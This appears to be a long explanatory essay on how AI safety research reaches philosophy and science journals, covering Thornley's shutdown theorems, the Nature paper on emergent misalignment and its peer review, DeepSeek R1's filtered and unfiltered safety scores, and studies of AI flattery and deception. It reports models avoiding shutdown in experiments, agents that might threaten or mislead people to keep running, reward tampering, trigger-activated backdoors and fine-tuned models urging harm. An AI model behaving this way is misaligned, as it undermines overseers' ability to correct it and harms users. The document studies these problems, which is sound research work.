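*Philosophical Studies*, a leading general philosophy journal, devoted a special issue to AI safety. The issue grew out of a 2023 fellowship for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco. Dan Hendrycks, the machine learning researcher who founded the center, edited the issue with Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a Rutgers philosopher who had held one of the fellowships. According to the center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the fellows wrote eighteen papers. In June 2023, the editors invited anyone to submit papers by 1 November.

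The issue came out in July 2025. Digitale Bibliotheek, the Dutch national library's online catalogue, lists 22 papers in it, totalling 584 pages. Several are about whose values an AI system should follow and how to choose when people disagree. Others are about deception, AI welfare, bias, and whether advanced agents would seek power. The issue probably explains why Azmi and colleagues found more AI safety papers in *Philosophical Studies* than in any other journal, since many of the articles were online before their June 2025 search.

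The opening paper, *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), argues that the field should include all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and should judge each on its merits. This definition would put work on biased hiring software in the same field as work on superintelligence, a grouping many researchers on both subjects would resist.

As with the special issues of the 2010s, the editors and authors overlapped. Kirk-Giannini co-wrote the opening paper, and seven of the 22 lead authors appear in the fellowship's news from 2023. But the issue also contains a good deal of criticism. Gallow and Sharadin, two of those seven, questioned Bostrom's claim that agents with different goals will seek the same means. In *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argued that if AI systems will inevitably fail, safety measures could make the catastrophe worse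 by giving the systems time to become more powerful before they fail.

### Why an agent might interfere with its off switch

In *The shutdown problem*, one of the most technical papers, Thornley (2024) tries to explain why it is hard to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Suppose an agent believes that someone will press its shutdown button with a probability of 30% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 80% if it tries to cause one. Thornley's first theorem implies that the agent will choose the 10% option if it prefers to keep running and the 80% option if it prefers to shut down. The proof relies on six conditions, most of which sound harmless. For example, the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of getting what it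 prefers, and cares only about results, so it doesn't mind interfering with the button.

The second theorem shows why it is difficult to create an agent that doesn't care whether it shuts down, which would be an obvious solution. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are "complete", meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It might find between zero and five facts in either a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long one. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer.

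If the agent values three facts in a short run exactly as much as two in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, at most six can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 and will care about the button in most situations.

Interfering usually means giving something up, such as time the agent could spend on its work. According to the third theorem, patient agents will often accept this trade-off. For example, a useful fact-finder should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. But then it would also give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding tomorrow's 101. More patient agents would give up even more.

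Developers could try to train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts this would be reliable, because there are so many ways to interfere. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, make threats, or build a decoy. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from interfering when an unusually good opportunity arises.

The theorems apply only to agents that meet the conditions, and they don't show whether real AI systems do. Thornley mainly wants to use them to find a solution, since a safe agent would have to break at least one condition. Thornley (2025) chose completeness as the condition to break. The proposed agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of equal length but has no preference between runs of different lengths. Unlike a tie, this lack of preference remains when one option improves slightly, so adding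 one fact to the longer run doesn't make the agent prefer it. The agent then has no reason to give anything up to change its chance of shutting down.

Wentworth and Lorell objected that agents with incomplete preferences would sometimes choose a plan that was worse by their own standards. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offered theorems to show that they need not. This exchange took place on forums before *Philosophical Studies* published Thornley's article.

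### Thorstad's reply on shutdown

In the preprint *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad (2026) accepts most of Thornley's conditions but denies that the theorems show much about catastrophe. He points out that an agent may have many goals, and one that cares about human welfare may prefer to shut down when it would otherwise destroy humanity. Someone who thinks shutdown failures could end in extinction must therefore also show that agents would care too little about people, which the theorems are not meant to prove.

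Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent wants from what it wants once someone has made a request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI system might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. Obedience alone solves only half the problem, because an obedient dog may still run away before anyone can give the order.

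The evidence from current models is mixed. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) reported in TMLR that they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When they were instructed to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, that shutdown took priority over everything else, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

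Thorstad objects that nothing harmful was at stake, that the evidence comes from one task, and that most of the remaining resistance to shutdown came from one model. Researchers at DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But developers can't assume that they will always give such clear instructions, and the models tested date from 2025.

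### Will AI improve itself out of control?

Thorstad's earlier paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), is in the same issue as Thornley's and criticises another major argument for AI catastrophe by challenging Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad and Thornley could both be right, because Thornley's argument requires agents that can interfere with an off switch, and those could arrive without such an explosion.

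Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence. The second is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced over forty US-approved new drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The third is that bottlenecks limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The fourth is that there are physical limits, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

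Finally, large increases in computing power seem to bring much smaller increases in ability. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad then examines the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the speed of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve the system further. Suppose design effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/*I*, the speed is proportional to *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time.

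Bostrom argued that recalcitrance would fall, citing Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. Thorstad replies that this history suggests rising recalcitrance, because the research effort behind each doubling grew eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, intelligence would grow only at a constant rate.

This objection is strong against Bostrom's use of Moore's law but weaker against runaway growth. An eighteen-fold rise in research effort over about 21 doublings means each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the one before. Suppose AI systems did all the research, and each doubling of capacity let a company run twice as many of them. Research effort would double each time while the effort required rose by 14%, so each doubling would take only 57% as long as the last. If the first took two years, infinitely many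 doublings would fit into less than five years.

In practice, something would stop a system's abilities from reaching infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that this would take infinitely many rounds of improvement, so the rounds would have to keep getting shorter. If every round takes at least a month, for example because a new model has to be trained, there can be no singularity in this strict sense. But a system that doubled its abilities every month would still improve about a thousandfold in ten months. Thorstad's bottlenecks matter most if they slow each round to years, which would give governments and rival companies time to react.

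Kirk-Giannini, who had edited the issue, replied in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), written with Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also use data on past progress to model when growth would accelerate. They posted the draft on a forum, where one reader disputed their assumption that twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research, arguing that identical copies would share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered that human researchers retrain and think of new ideas, so copies could too, and that a company that keeps hiring eventually has to accept weaker candidates.

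### Older journals and a new one

*Minds and Machines* published Bostrom's 2012 paper on AI goals and one of the most influential papers on whose values AI should follow, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) by Iason Gabriel of DeepMind. Gabriel distinguished between AI systems that follow a person's instructions, those that do what the person intends, and those that serve the person's preferences, interests or values. These aims can conflict, as when someone asks for help with a plan that will hurt them. Gabriel argued that because people disagree about morality, developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the one true moral theory.

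*Synthese*, a journal best known for logic and the philosophy of science, published a more technical paper by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues in 2021, two years after the preprint. It concerns reward tampering, in which an agent gets a high score by changing how its score is calculated instead of doing its task. Everitt and colleagues used causal diagrams to work out which designs give an agent a reason to tamper. One remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. But such an agent may try to stop people from correcting a faulty reward function, which is similar to Thornley's problem.

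Ethics journals are more open to criticism of alignment itself. In *Ethics and Information Technology*, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues (2025) argued that training chatbots on human feedback cannot resolve conflicts between being helpful, harmless and honest. In *AI and Ethics*, Simon Friederich argued that an AGI that always did what its operators wanted would be dangerous because it would give them too much power.

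*Philosophy of AI* is the newest of these outlets. In the first volume's editorial, co-founder Löhr writes that no other journal in the analytic philosophy of AI was fully open access. It charges authors nothing. The first volume (2025) includes a target article with replies from critics, a format that *Journal of Consciousness Studies* had used for Chalmers. The article, *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), starts from the assumption that AI will destroy humanity and lists four ways people might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying people, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

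If each story has a 50% chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. One critic, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), thought this approach divided up the possibilities better and so led to better-justified probabilities. The probabilities are still guesses, as they were in Baum's fault tree. The second volume of *Philosophy of AI* (2026) covers other subjects, mainly consciousness, language and human dignity. None of its twelve papers has "safety" or "alignment" in its title.

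### What referees change and what they miss

Thorstad's paper shows what can change between draft and publication. Thorstad called the growth assumptions behind the singularity "implausible" in the working paper (2022) but "undersupported" in the published abstract. The second claim is easier to defend because it requires only that the existing arguments fail. Thorstad also added a discussion of scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more data and computing power, and thanked an anonymous referee for pressing the point.

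In the published abstract, Thornley writes that the theorems "suggest" agents will often interfere with the button, where the preprint has "show". Thornley last revised the preprint the day after the journal accepted the paper, so the softer wording may have come after acceptance rather than from referees.

Philosophers are particularly good at finding the missing step in an argument. For example, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will seek it. Money would help most people, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. Anyone predicting a catastrophe must also argue that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

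The same paper shows how little experimental evidence this work can contain. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This single conversation about an imaginary case reveals more about what the model knows than about how it would act with real power. Levinstein and Herrmann did better in the special issue. They tested two methods of detecting from a language model's internal activity whether it believes a statement, and found that both failed on simple changes such as adding "not". Experimenters also read some of this philosophy. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning records of AI agents at work into shutdown tests, cites Thornley's article.

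The special issue was less delayed than philosophy's reputation would suggest. The journal accepted Thorstad's paper four and a half months after the submission deadline, Thornley's after five, and D’Alessandro's (2024) *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* after almost seven. All three papers were online by the end of June 2024, a year before the printed issue. However, Thorstad's took 18 months counting from the first draft.

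When posting *Rebooting the singularity* on the forum, Kirk-Giannini described another drawback of writing for a journal. The authors had limited space and could not use arguments that relied on their own guesses without published evidence. Many forum arguments about AI timelines rely on such guesses. A forum reader also compared the paper's figures with the source and noticed that the authors had written 0.082 instead of 0.82, an error that a philosophical referee might not have caught.

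## How do safety findings get into Nature and Science?

*Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) publish research from every science, and journalists follow them closely. Their editors want results that will interest scientists in other fields, whereas for TMLR it is enough that some researchers in the same area could learn something. *Nature* and *Science* reject more than nine in ten submissions, most of them without review, so few safety papers get in.

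### Research articles and commentary

These journals also print news, opinion and policy proposals, and people often cite all of it as "a paper in *Science*".

The best-known safety article of this kind is "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors published in *Science* in May 2024. They argued that companies were building autonomous AI faster than anyone was learning to control it. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to be able to license and restrict the most powerful systems. The article contains no experiment and appeared in the Policy Forum, a section for short pieces on science and public policy. A month earlier, the same section carried an article by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, who argued that governments should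 not let anyone build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. One reason they gave was that such an agent might behave well only while people were testing it, as Bostrom had warned.

*Science*'s editors decide whether to send a Policy Forum article to referees. Either way, the article is good evidence of what its authors recommend, but its arguments are no stronger than they would be in an online forum post.

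*Nature* also mixes research and commentary. When it published the paper on "emergent misalignment" described below, it ran a commentary called "LLMs behaving badly", which *Nature*'s press release listed under the paper. A reader can recognise a refereed article in *Nature* by the submission and acceptance dates on its first page and a note at the end thanking the reviewers.

### A model trained to write insecure code

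In February 2025 Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, and seven colleagues posted a preprint about an accidental discovery. They had fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model then began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) appeared at ICML while *Nature* was still reviewing another version of the paper. *Nature* received that version on 18 April 2025, accepted it on 19 November and published it online on 14 January 2026, almost eleven months after the preprint.

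Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks...*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each answer contained only code, with a security hole that the answer did not mention. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An unmodified GPT-4o judged how harmful each answer was on a scale from 0 to 100, and a similar judge removed answers that made no sense.

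The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, the fine-tuned model wrote that humans should be enslaved. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time after the same training.

Betley and colleagues compared the model with three others, each of which tested a possible explanation:

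- They trained one on the same kind of requests with secure answers. It did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect.
- They trained another on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for security holes, for example to teach a class. It did not become broadly misaligned either, so the code alone could not explain the effect.
- They "jailbroke" a third, training it to stop refusing harmful requests. It helped users who asked for something harmful but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code model did roughly the reverse, since it usually still refused openly harmful requests.

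Betley and colleagues inferred from the second comparison that the apparent intention behind the answers matters. Slipping a security hole into a stranger's program looks malicious, but writing the same code for a security class does not. They also trained models that behaved badly only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so a company could test such a model thoroughly and see nothing wrong.

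### What the referees asked for

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the authors' replies in the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The file lists three referees, but the third reviewed the paper jointly with one of the others, so there were two separate reports.

Referee 1 liked the paper from the start, calling the leap from insecure code to hatred of humanity "very surprising". This referee thought growing public concern about AI values justified publishing in a widely read journal instead of only at a specialist conference, and mostly made requests about explanation. Referee 2 found the observations original but "of questionable significance", because few developers would train a product on insecure code, and wanted much more evidence.

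| Referee | Request | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain how the effect differs from other ways in which training goes wrong | Added a discussion and rewrote the introduction |
| 1 | Say which hypothesis each experiment tests | Reorganised the results around hypotheses |
| 1 | Discuss models that seem to want harm for its own sake | Discussed "toxic persona" traits but declined to claim that the models have goals |
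| 2 | Try training data on other subjects | Ran no new experiments; summarised other teams' results |
| 2 | Add controls to an experiment with number sequences | Ran two, which showed little or no misalignment |
| 2 | Repeat the tests with less randomness in the model's answers | Did so; the effect remained |
| 2 | Check the AI judge against people | Pointed to their own manual checks and described some failures |
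| 2 | Explain the mechanism inside the model | Summarised other teams' work |
| 2 | Test defences | Added a paragraph on other teams' defences |
| 2 | Stop calling the effect "emergent" | Kept the word and explained it |

Betley and colleagues met most of Referee 1's requests but few of Referee 2's larger ones. They could cite other teams' experiments because the preprint had prompted so much research while *Nature* was considering the paper. Some of these teams had produced misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Referee 2 objected that these results were not in the paper and that most had not been peer reviewed. Betley and colleagues answered that they had asked the editor, who said they could cite the experiments without repeating them.

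One of the works Betley and colleagues relied on most was *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues compared a model's internal activity before and after the harmful training and found several features associated with misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the behaviour most strongly. Training the model on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. ICLR later reviewed and accepted the paper, but Betley and colleagues had already used it to answer their own referee.

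In the second round, Referee 2's main objection was that the finding was not surprising. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. The referee argued that if a small dataset can switch refusal off, it will naturally affect every subject. Betley and colleagues replied that the referee had confused two problems. A model without refusals helps people who want to do harm, whereas theirs volunteered harmful advice to people who had asked an innocent question. The jailbroken control supports this distinction, because it had lost its refusals without becoming broadly misaligned. The objection still improved the paper, since the published introduction now makes the distinction early and at some length.

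The argument about the word "emergent" went less well for the authors. In complex systems research, the word describes behaviour that a whole system has but its individual parts do not. Referee 2 called its use here hype and told them not to make "a reputable interdisciplinary venue like Nature complicit in this confusion". They first replied that other papers already used the term, which was a weak argument. They then cited a well-known definition from language model research, under which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not.

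That definition fits the insecure-code results, since the effect was nearly absent in weaker models, but it fits the follow-up work badly. Betley and colleagues wrote in their first reply that another team found the effect in every model it tested, including one with only half a billion parameters. The title of the *Nature* article does not include the term, although the text uses it throughout.

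Referee 1 recommended acceptance. Referee 2 still had "substantial reservations" and listed four conditions for changing their mind, including a rigorous analysis of the mechanism and tests of defences. The authors replied that studies of large language models rarely contain such an analysis and that defences were outside the paper's scope. *Nature* published the paper anyway, as its editors are free to do. The paper was accepted with one favourable report out of two and an editor's agreement, which is weaker than the unanimous approval many readers probably imagine.

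### The choice of questions

The 20% figure depends heavily on the eight questions, which Betley and colleagues had selected. The rate was much lower on 48 other questions that they had preregistered. One forum critic put it at 5.7%, barely above the jailbroken model's 5.2%, and complained that the paper's most striking results all came from hand-picked questions or from questions reworded to look more like the training data. Referee 2 made a similar point and added that the rate on the preregistered questions was about 3% or less in every model except GPT-4o.

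Betley and colleagues told the referee they wanted to show that the effect exists, and that its exact size matters little because it varies with the model and the question. They wrote that a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few per cent of the time. They also pointed to worse scores on two large public tests, one of truthfulness and one of ethical behaviour in games. They added results for GPT-4.1, which gave many more misaligned answers to the preregistered questions than GPT-4o had.

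These are good answers to doubts that the effect is real, but they do not make 20% a fair estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The authors also argued that other researchers had adopted their eight questions, but reusing the questions does not correct for how they were selected. The article now describes the questions as "selected" and warns that the tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice, but its abstract gives the highest figure, misaligned answers in "as many as 50% of cases".

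### What the conference version lacked

The ICML paper is 26 pages long in the proceedings, while the *Nature* article is six pages plus methods and supplementary material. Betley and colleagues rewrote every section for readers outside machine learning. They also added a ninth author, Megha Srivastava of Stanford, one of the four people who did most of the writing.

The article summarises the insecure-code experiment as previous work and presents three further sets of results. In the first, the researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. Its answers often included numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. They deleted the instruction, trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences and found that it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The effect was strongest when they worded a question to resemble the training data.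 The dataset contains only numbers, so a company that screened it for harmful text would find none.

The second set of results tracks how the misalignment develops during training. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on secure or insecure code and tested them every ten steps. The two groups diverged first in how they wrote code, then in their other behaviour after about 40 steps. The insecure group then kept improving at the coding task while its misalignment grew. Betley and colleagues concluded that a developer could not expect to solve the problem just by stopping training early.

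The third concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the training that makes them helpful and safe. Base models trained on insecure code also became misaligned. This counts against some people's suspicion that safety training caused the effect, perhaps by teaching the model what bad behaviour looks like. But the base models answered every question with code, so the researchers had to present the questions as part of a web programming task. Referee 2 complained that this was too close to the training data. In the published version, Betley and colleagues advise caution about the exact rates, because an answer such as a pop-up message reading "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

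All three sets of results were already in the manuscript that the referees first read, including the number sequences, which the article calls its "first new result". Peer review mainly added the two extra controls for the number experiment, the test with less randomness, clearer definitions and a much better account of how the finding relates to other work. The section on defences is also useful to developers. For instance, it reports Wang and colleagues' finding that misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure.

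### DeepSeek opens its model to referees

In September 2025 *Nature* published a paper about R1, a commercial reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. Journalists described R1 as the first major language model to go through peer review. One of the referees was Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news story reprinted by Scientific American, he welcomed the precedent, saying it is very hard to evaluate a system's risks if companies do not share how they built it.

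DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, as its January preprint described. The model made many attempts at math and programming problems and received a reward when its final answer was correct. After the referees' comments, DeepSeek gave more detail about the training data and the model's safety, and cut back on language that made the model sound human. The supplementary material gave the first figure for the cost of training R1, $294,000 on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

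Some people at OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. In the supplement to the DeepSeek-AI Team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the company acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them on purpose. DeepSeek did not release the training data, so the referees could not check. Tunstall, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but noted that other laboratories had reached high performance with the same method without copying, which shows that DeepSeek had no need to copy.

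The supplement contains a safety report of more than ten pages. DeepSeek ran R1 through six public safety tests, wrote 1,120 questions of its own in Chinese and English, and tested the model in other languages and against jailbreaks. It reported R1's results with and without the filter it uses on its own service. The filter checks each user's message for listed keywords. If it finds one, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, which checks the answer against eleven rules and can have it withdrawn.

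The table gives the percentage of safe answers on HarmBench, where the filter made the most difference, and on average across all six tests.

| Model | HarmBench | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 94.6 |
| o1 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 92.2 |
| R1 with the filter | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| R1 without the filter | 35.0 | 85.9 |

DeepSeek concluded from these figures that R1 is about as safe as its competitors, which is true only of R1 with the filter. Anyone can download the model and run it without one, and people had already downloaded it 10.9 million times, so the bottom row describes what many of them use. DeepSeek explained that R1 did badly on HarmBench mostly because it failed to refuse requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, which is less alarming than giving instructions for a weapon. The company also recommended that other developers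 install a similar filter. Without the second set of figures, which DeepSeek printed in brackets beside the first, outsiders could not have seen how much the safety of the service depended on the filter.

A researcher in AI governance criticised DeepSeek's *Nature* paper in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, another journal from the same publisher, for saying too little about where its data came from and nothing about who is responsible for harmful output. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, a blog post about the critique, adds that the safety tests were all static, whereas real attackers adapt. DeepSeek did test jailbreaks, but it built these tests by extending its fixed set of questions, so the objection mostly holds.

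Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed DeepSeek's paper on R1, praised the company for having "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*. But he thought people read too much into the text R1 writes before it answers. DeepSeek had reported that phrases such as "wait" and "aha moment" became more common during training and took this as a sign of reflection. Kambhampati pointed out that the training rewarded every word that led up to a correct answer, including detours and dead ends, so the training gives no reason to think these words describe how the model reached its answer. This matters for safety because developers who read a model's reasoning to look for bad intentions need that reasoning to be accurate. The referees got DeepSeek to tone down its language,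 but they could not determine how the model actually reaches its answers.

### Experiments on flattery and deception

Other safety findings in these journals also concern behaviour that readers can understand without knowing how a model works. In March 2026 *Science* published a study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues on flattery by AI models. They gave eleven leading models people's accounts of personal dilemmas and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than human advisers did, even when the user had deceived someone or broken the law. In experiments with about 2,400 people, participants who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the flattery.

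Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with people to measure how models' writing affects readers, so their study is stronger evidence of harm than one that measures only what a model writes, like Betley and colleagues'. But Cheng and colleagues measured the effects shortly after the conversation, so their study doesn't show whether people's relationships suffer in the long run.

In 2024, PNAS published an earlier study by Thilo Hagendorff on whether language models can deceive. In one scenario, a burglar asks which room contains a valuable object, and the model has to choose what to tell him. GPT-4 chose the misleading answer in 99% of the simple scenarios. When the burglar expected a lie, it succeeded in misleading him about 71% of the time if prompted to reason step by step. The study shows that GPT-4 could work out which statement would create a false belief, but it is poor evidence that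 the model would deceive its own users, because the scenarios strongly encouraged deception.

### What the journals gain and what they require

The emergent misalignment paper suited *Nature* because anyone can understand its result from one sentence. The press release repeated the remark about enslaving humans. DeepSeek's paper made the cover, and Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported that Chinese social media users celebrated the "first LLM company to be peer-reviewed". A careful study showing that a popular safety method works slightly worse than people thought would have little chance of such treatment, although it might be more useful to developers.

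Early publicity can also help a paper through review at *Nature*, at least with some referees. Referee 1 counted the follow-up research as a sign of the paper's importance, and the authors told Referee 2 that the paper had collected 72 citations in just over seven months. Publicity also makes a paper awkward to change. The authors defended the word "emergent" on the grounds that others were already using it.

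*Nature* gives papers little space. Its article on R1 occupies pages 633 to 638, according to Nature Asia (2025), and the supplement runs to 83 pages. The safety report is in the supplement, where most readers will never see it. Betley and colleagues cited *Nature*'s length limit when they declined to investigate the mechanism and again when they declined to test defences. TMLR has no such limit, so they could not have given a referee there that reason.

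*Nature* and *Science* both allow preprints. *Nature* will also consider work from a conference paper if the new version adds enough, which is how Betley and colleagues could publish at both ICML and *Nature*. TMLR would have refused a second version of any results already published at ICML.

Journalists usually receive *Nature*'s papers a few days early under an embargo, a promise not to report on them before a set time. This gives them time to interview outside experts and prevents any newspaper from publishing first. An embargo has little effect on a safety paper that has been on arXiv for most of a year. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published follow-up research on emergent misalignment before *Nature*'s article came out. The press release mainly reached people who don't read preprints, including officials and the general public.

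Authors can publish in *Nature* for free if they leave the article behind its paywall. Making it open access, so that anyone can read it for free, costs more than $12,000, although a funder or university often pays. Betley and colleagues' article is open access. A small research group without such support can still make its findings free to read by posting a preprint at no charge.

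## Does journal review make safety findings more reliable?

Referees persuaded Betley and colleagues to add controls and define their terms, but one paper cannot show whether review usually helps. Review could make findings more reliable if reviewers picked the better papers, caught errors, or got authors to narrow claims that went beyond the evidence. Researchers have tested whether reviewers do each of these things, but mostly at machine learning conferences and medical journals rather than on safety papers.

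### Picking the better papers

In 2014 NeurIPS chose about a tenth of its submissions at random and had two independent committees judge each one. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment as program chairs, revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). NeurIPS repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. This time the committees did not know that some papers had a second copy.

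| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. They agreed more about which papers to reject than about which to accept, and they agreed least about which were the best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for a talk or a spotlight and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. If editors at *Nature* and *Science* are no more consistent, their choice among good safety papers is partly luck.

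Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers to explain the disagreements. About half the time, the reviewers replied that the paper was borderline. In other cases, the committees disagreed about how much the work mattered, or one had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

Reviewers were also inconsistent about possible harm. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Whether anyone questions publishing a new attack on language models may therefore depend on who reviews it.

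Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to find the source of the disagreement. They treated each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After correcting for harshness, they found that quality and personal opinion each explained about half of the remaining variation.

Cortes and Lawrence then checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant relationship with later citations. They traced 680 of the rejected papers to other outlets, and among these, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that reviewers could recognise poor papers well but were bad at identifying good ones. But citations measure influence, and an influential paper can be wrong.

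Conference committees have a limited number of places to give out, whereas a journal can accept every paper that meets its standard. Reviewers of safety papers may still disagree more than most, because someone who considers an AI catastrophe impossible will see little point in a paper on preventing one. Even if review removed only the weakest work, it would help a developer choosing a safety method from hundreds of papers.

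### Finding errors

The best-known test of whether reviewers notice errors comes from medicine. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers, then sent the papers one after another to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of reviewers found one major error or none.

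Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to a training course or a self-teaching package, and these reviewers did only slightly better than the rest. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

A journal normally uses several reviewers, who together catch more errors than one would. If each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing any given error, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7³, or about 34%, so together they would find roughly six of the nine errors. In practice they would probably find fewer, because reviewers tend to notice the same easy errors. The *BMJ*'s reviewers most often found a flaw in how the trial had assigned patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the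 other reviewers.

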